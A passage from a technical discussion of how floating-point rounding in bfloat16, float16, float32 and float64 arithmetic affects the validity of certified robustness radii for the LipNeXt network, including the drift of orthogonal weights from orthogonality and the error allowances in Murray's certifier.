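LipNeXt's certificates may still be valid, because many accelerators multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in float32, which causes much less error than rounding every sum to 16 bits. Murray leaves analyzing this to future work. But the risk is hard to dismiss, because one bfloat16 operation can have eight times the error of a float16 one. If the radii of false certificates grew in proportion, they would reach about 0.07, half of 36/255. That extrapolation is based on much smaller networks and on points chosen close to the boundary.

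The weights also need checking, because rounding LipNeXt's orthogonal matrices to bfloat16 leaves them only approximately orthogonal. A 32-block network applies 96 such matrices, so if rounding raised each spectral norm by 0.1%, the product bound would rise by about 10%. A certifier can correct for this by computing upper bounds on the norms of the stored weights.

A network trained in bfloat16 can run in float32, which represents every bfloat16 number exactly. This would make the actual rounding errors much smaller, but Murray's allowance for them would probably still be too large. For a typical orthogonal matrix of width 4,096, the norm of $|W|$ is about 51, so one multiplication adds about 1.2% of the activations' length to the allowance. An ImageNet photograph can have an ℓ2 length of about 200. If the network preserves that length, a single multiplication adds about 2.5 to $D_k$, which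 is more than the margin of 1.41 that a radius of 1 requires.

In float64 the same allowance would be about 500 million times smaller, and so negligible. But float64 is much slower on most accelerators, and the certificate would cover only the float64 network, not a bfloat16 copy.
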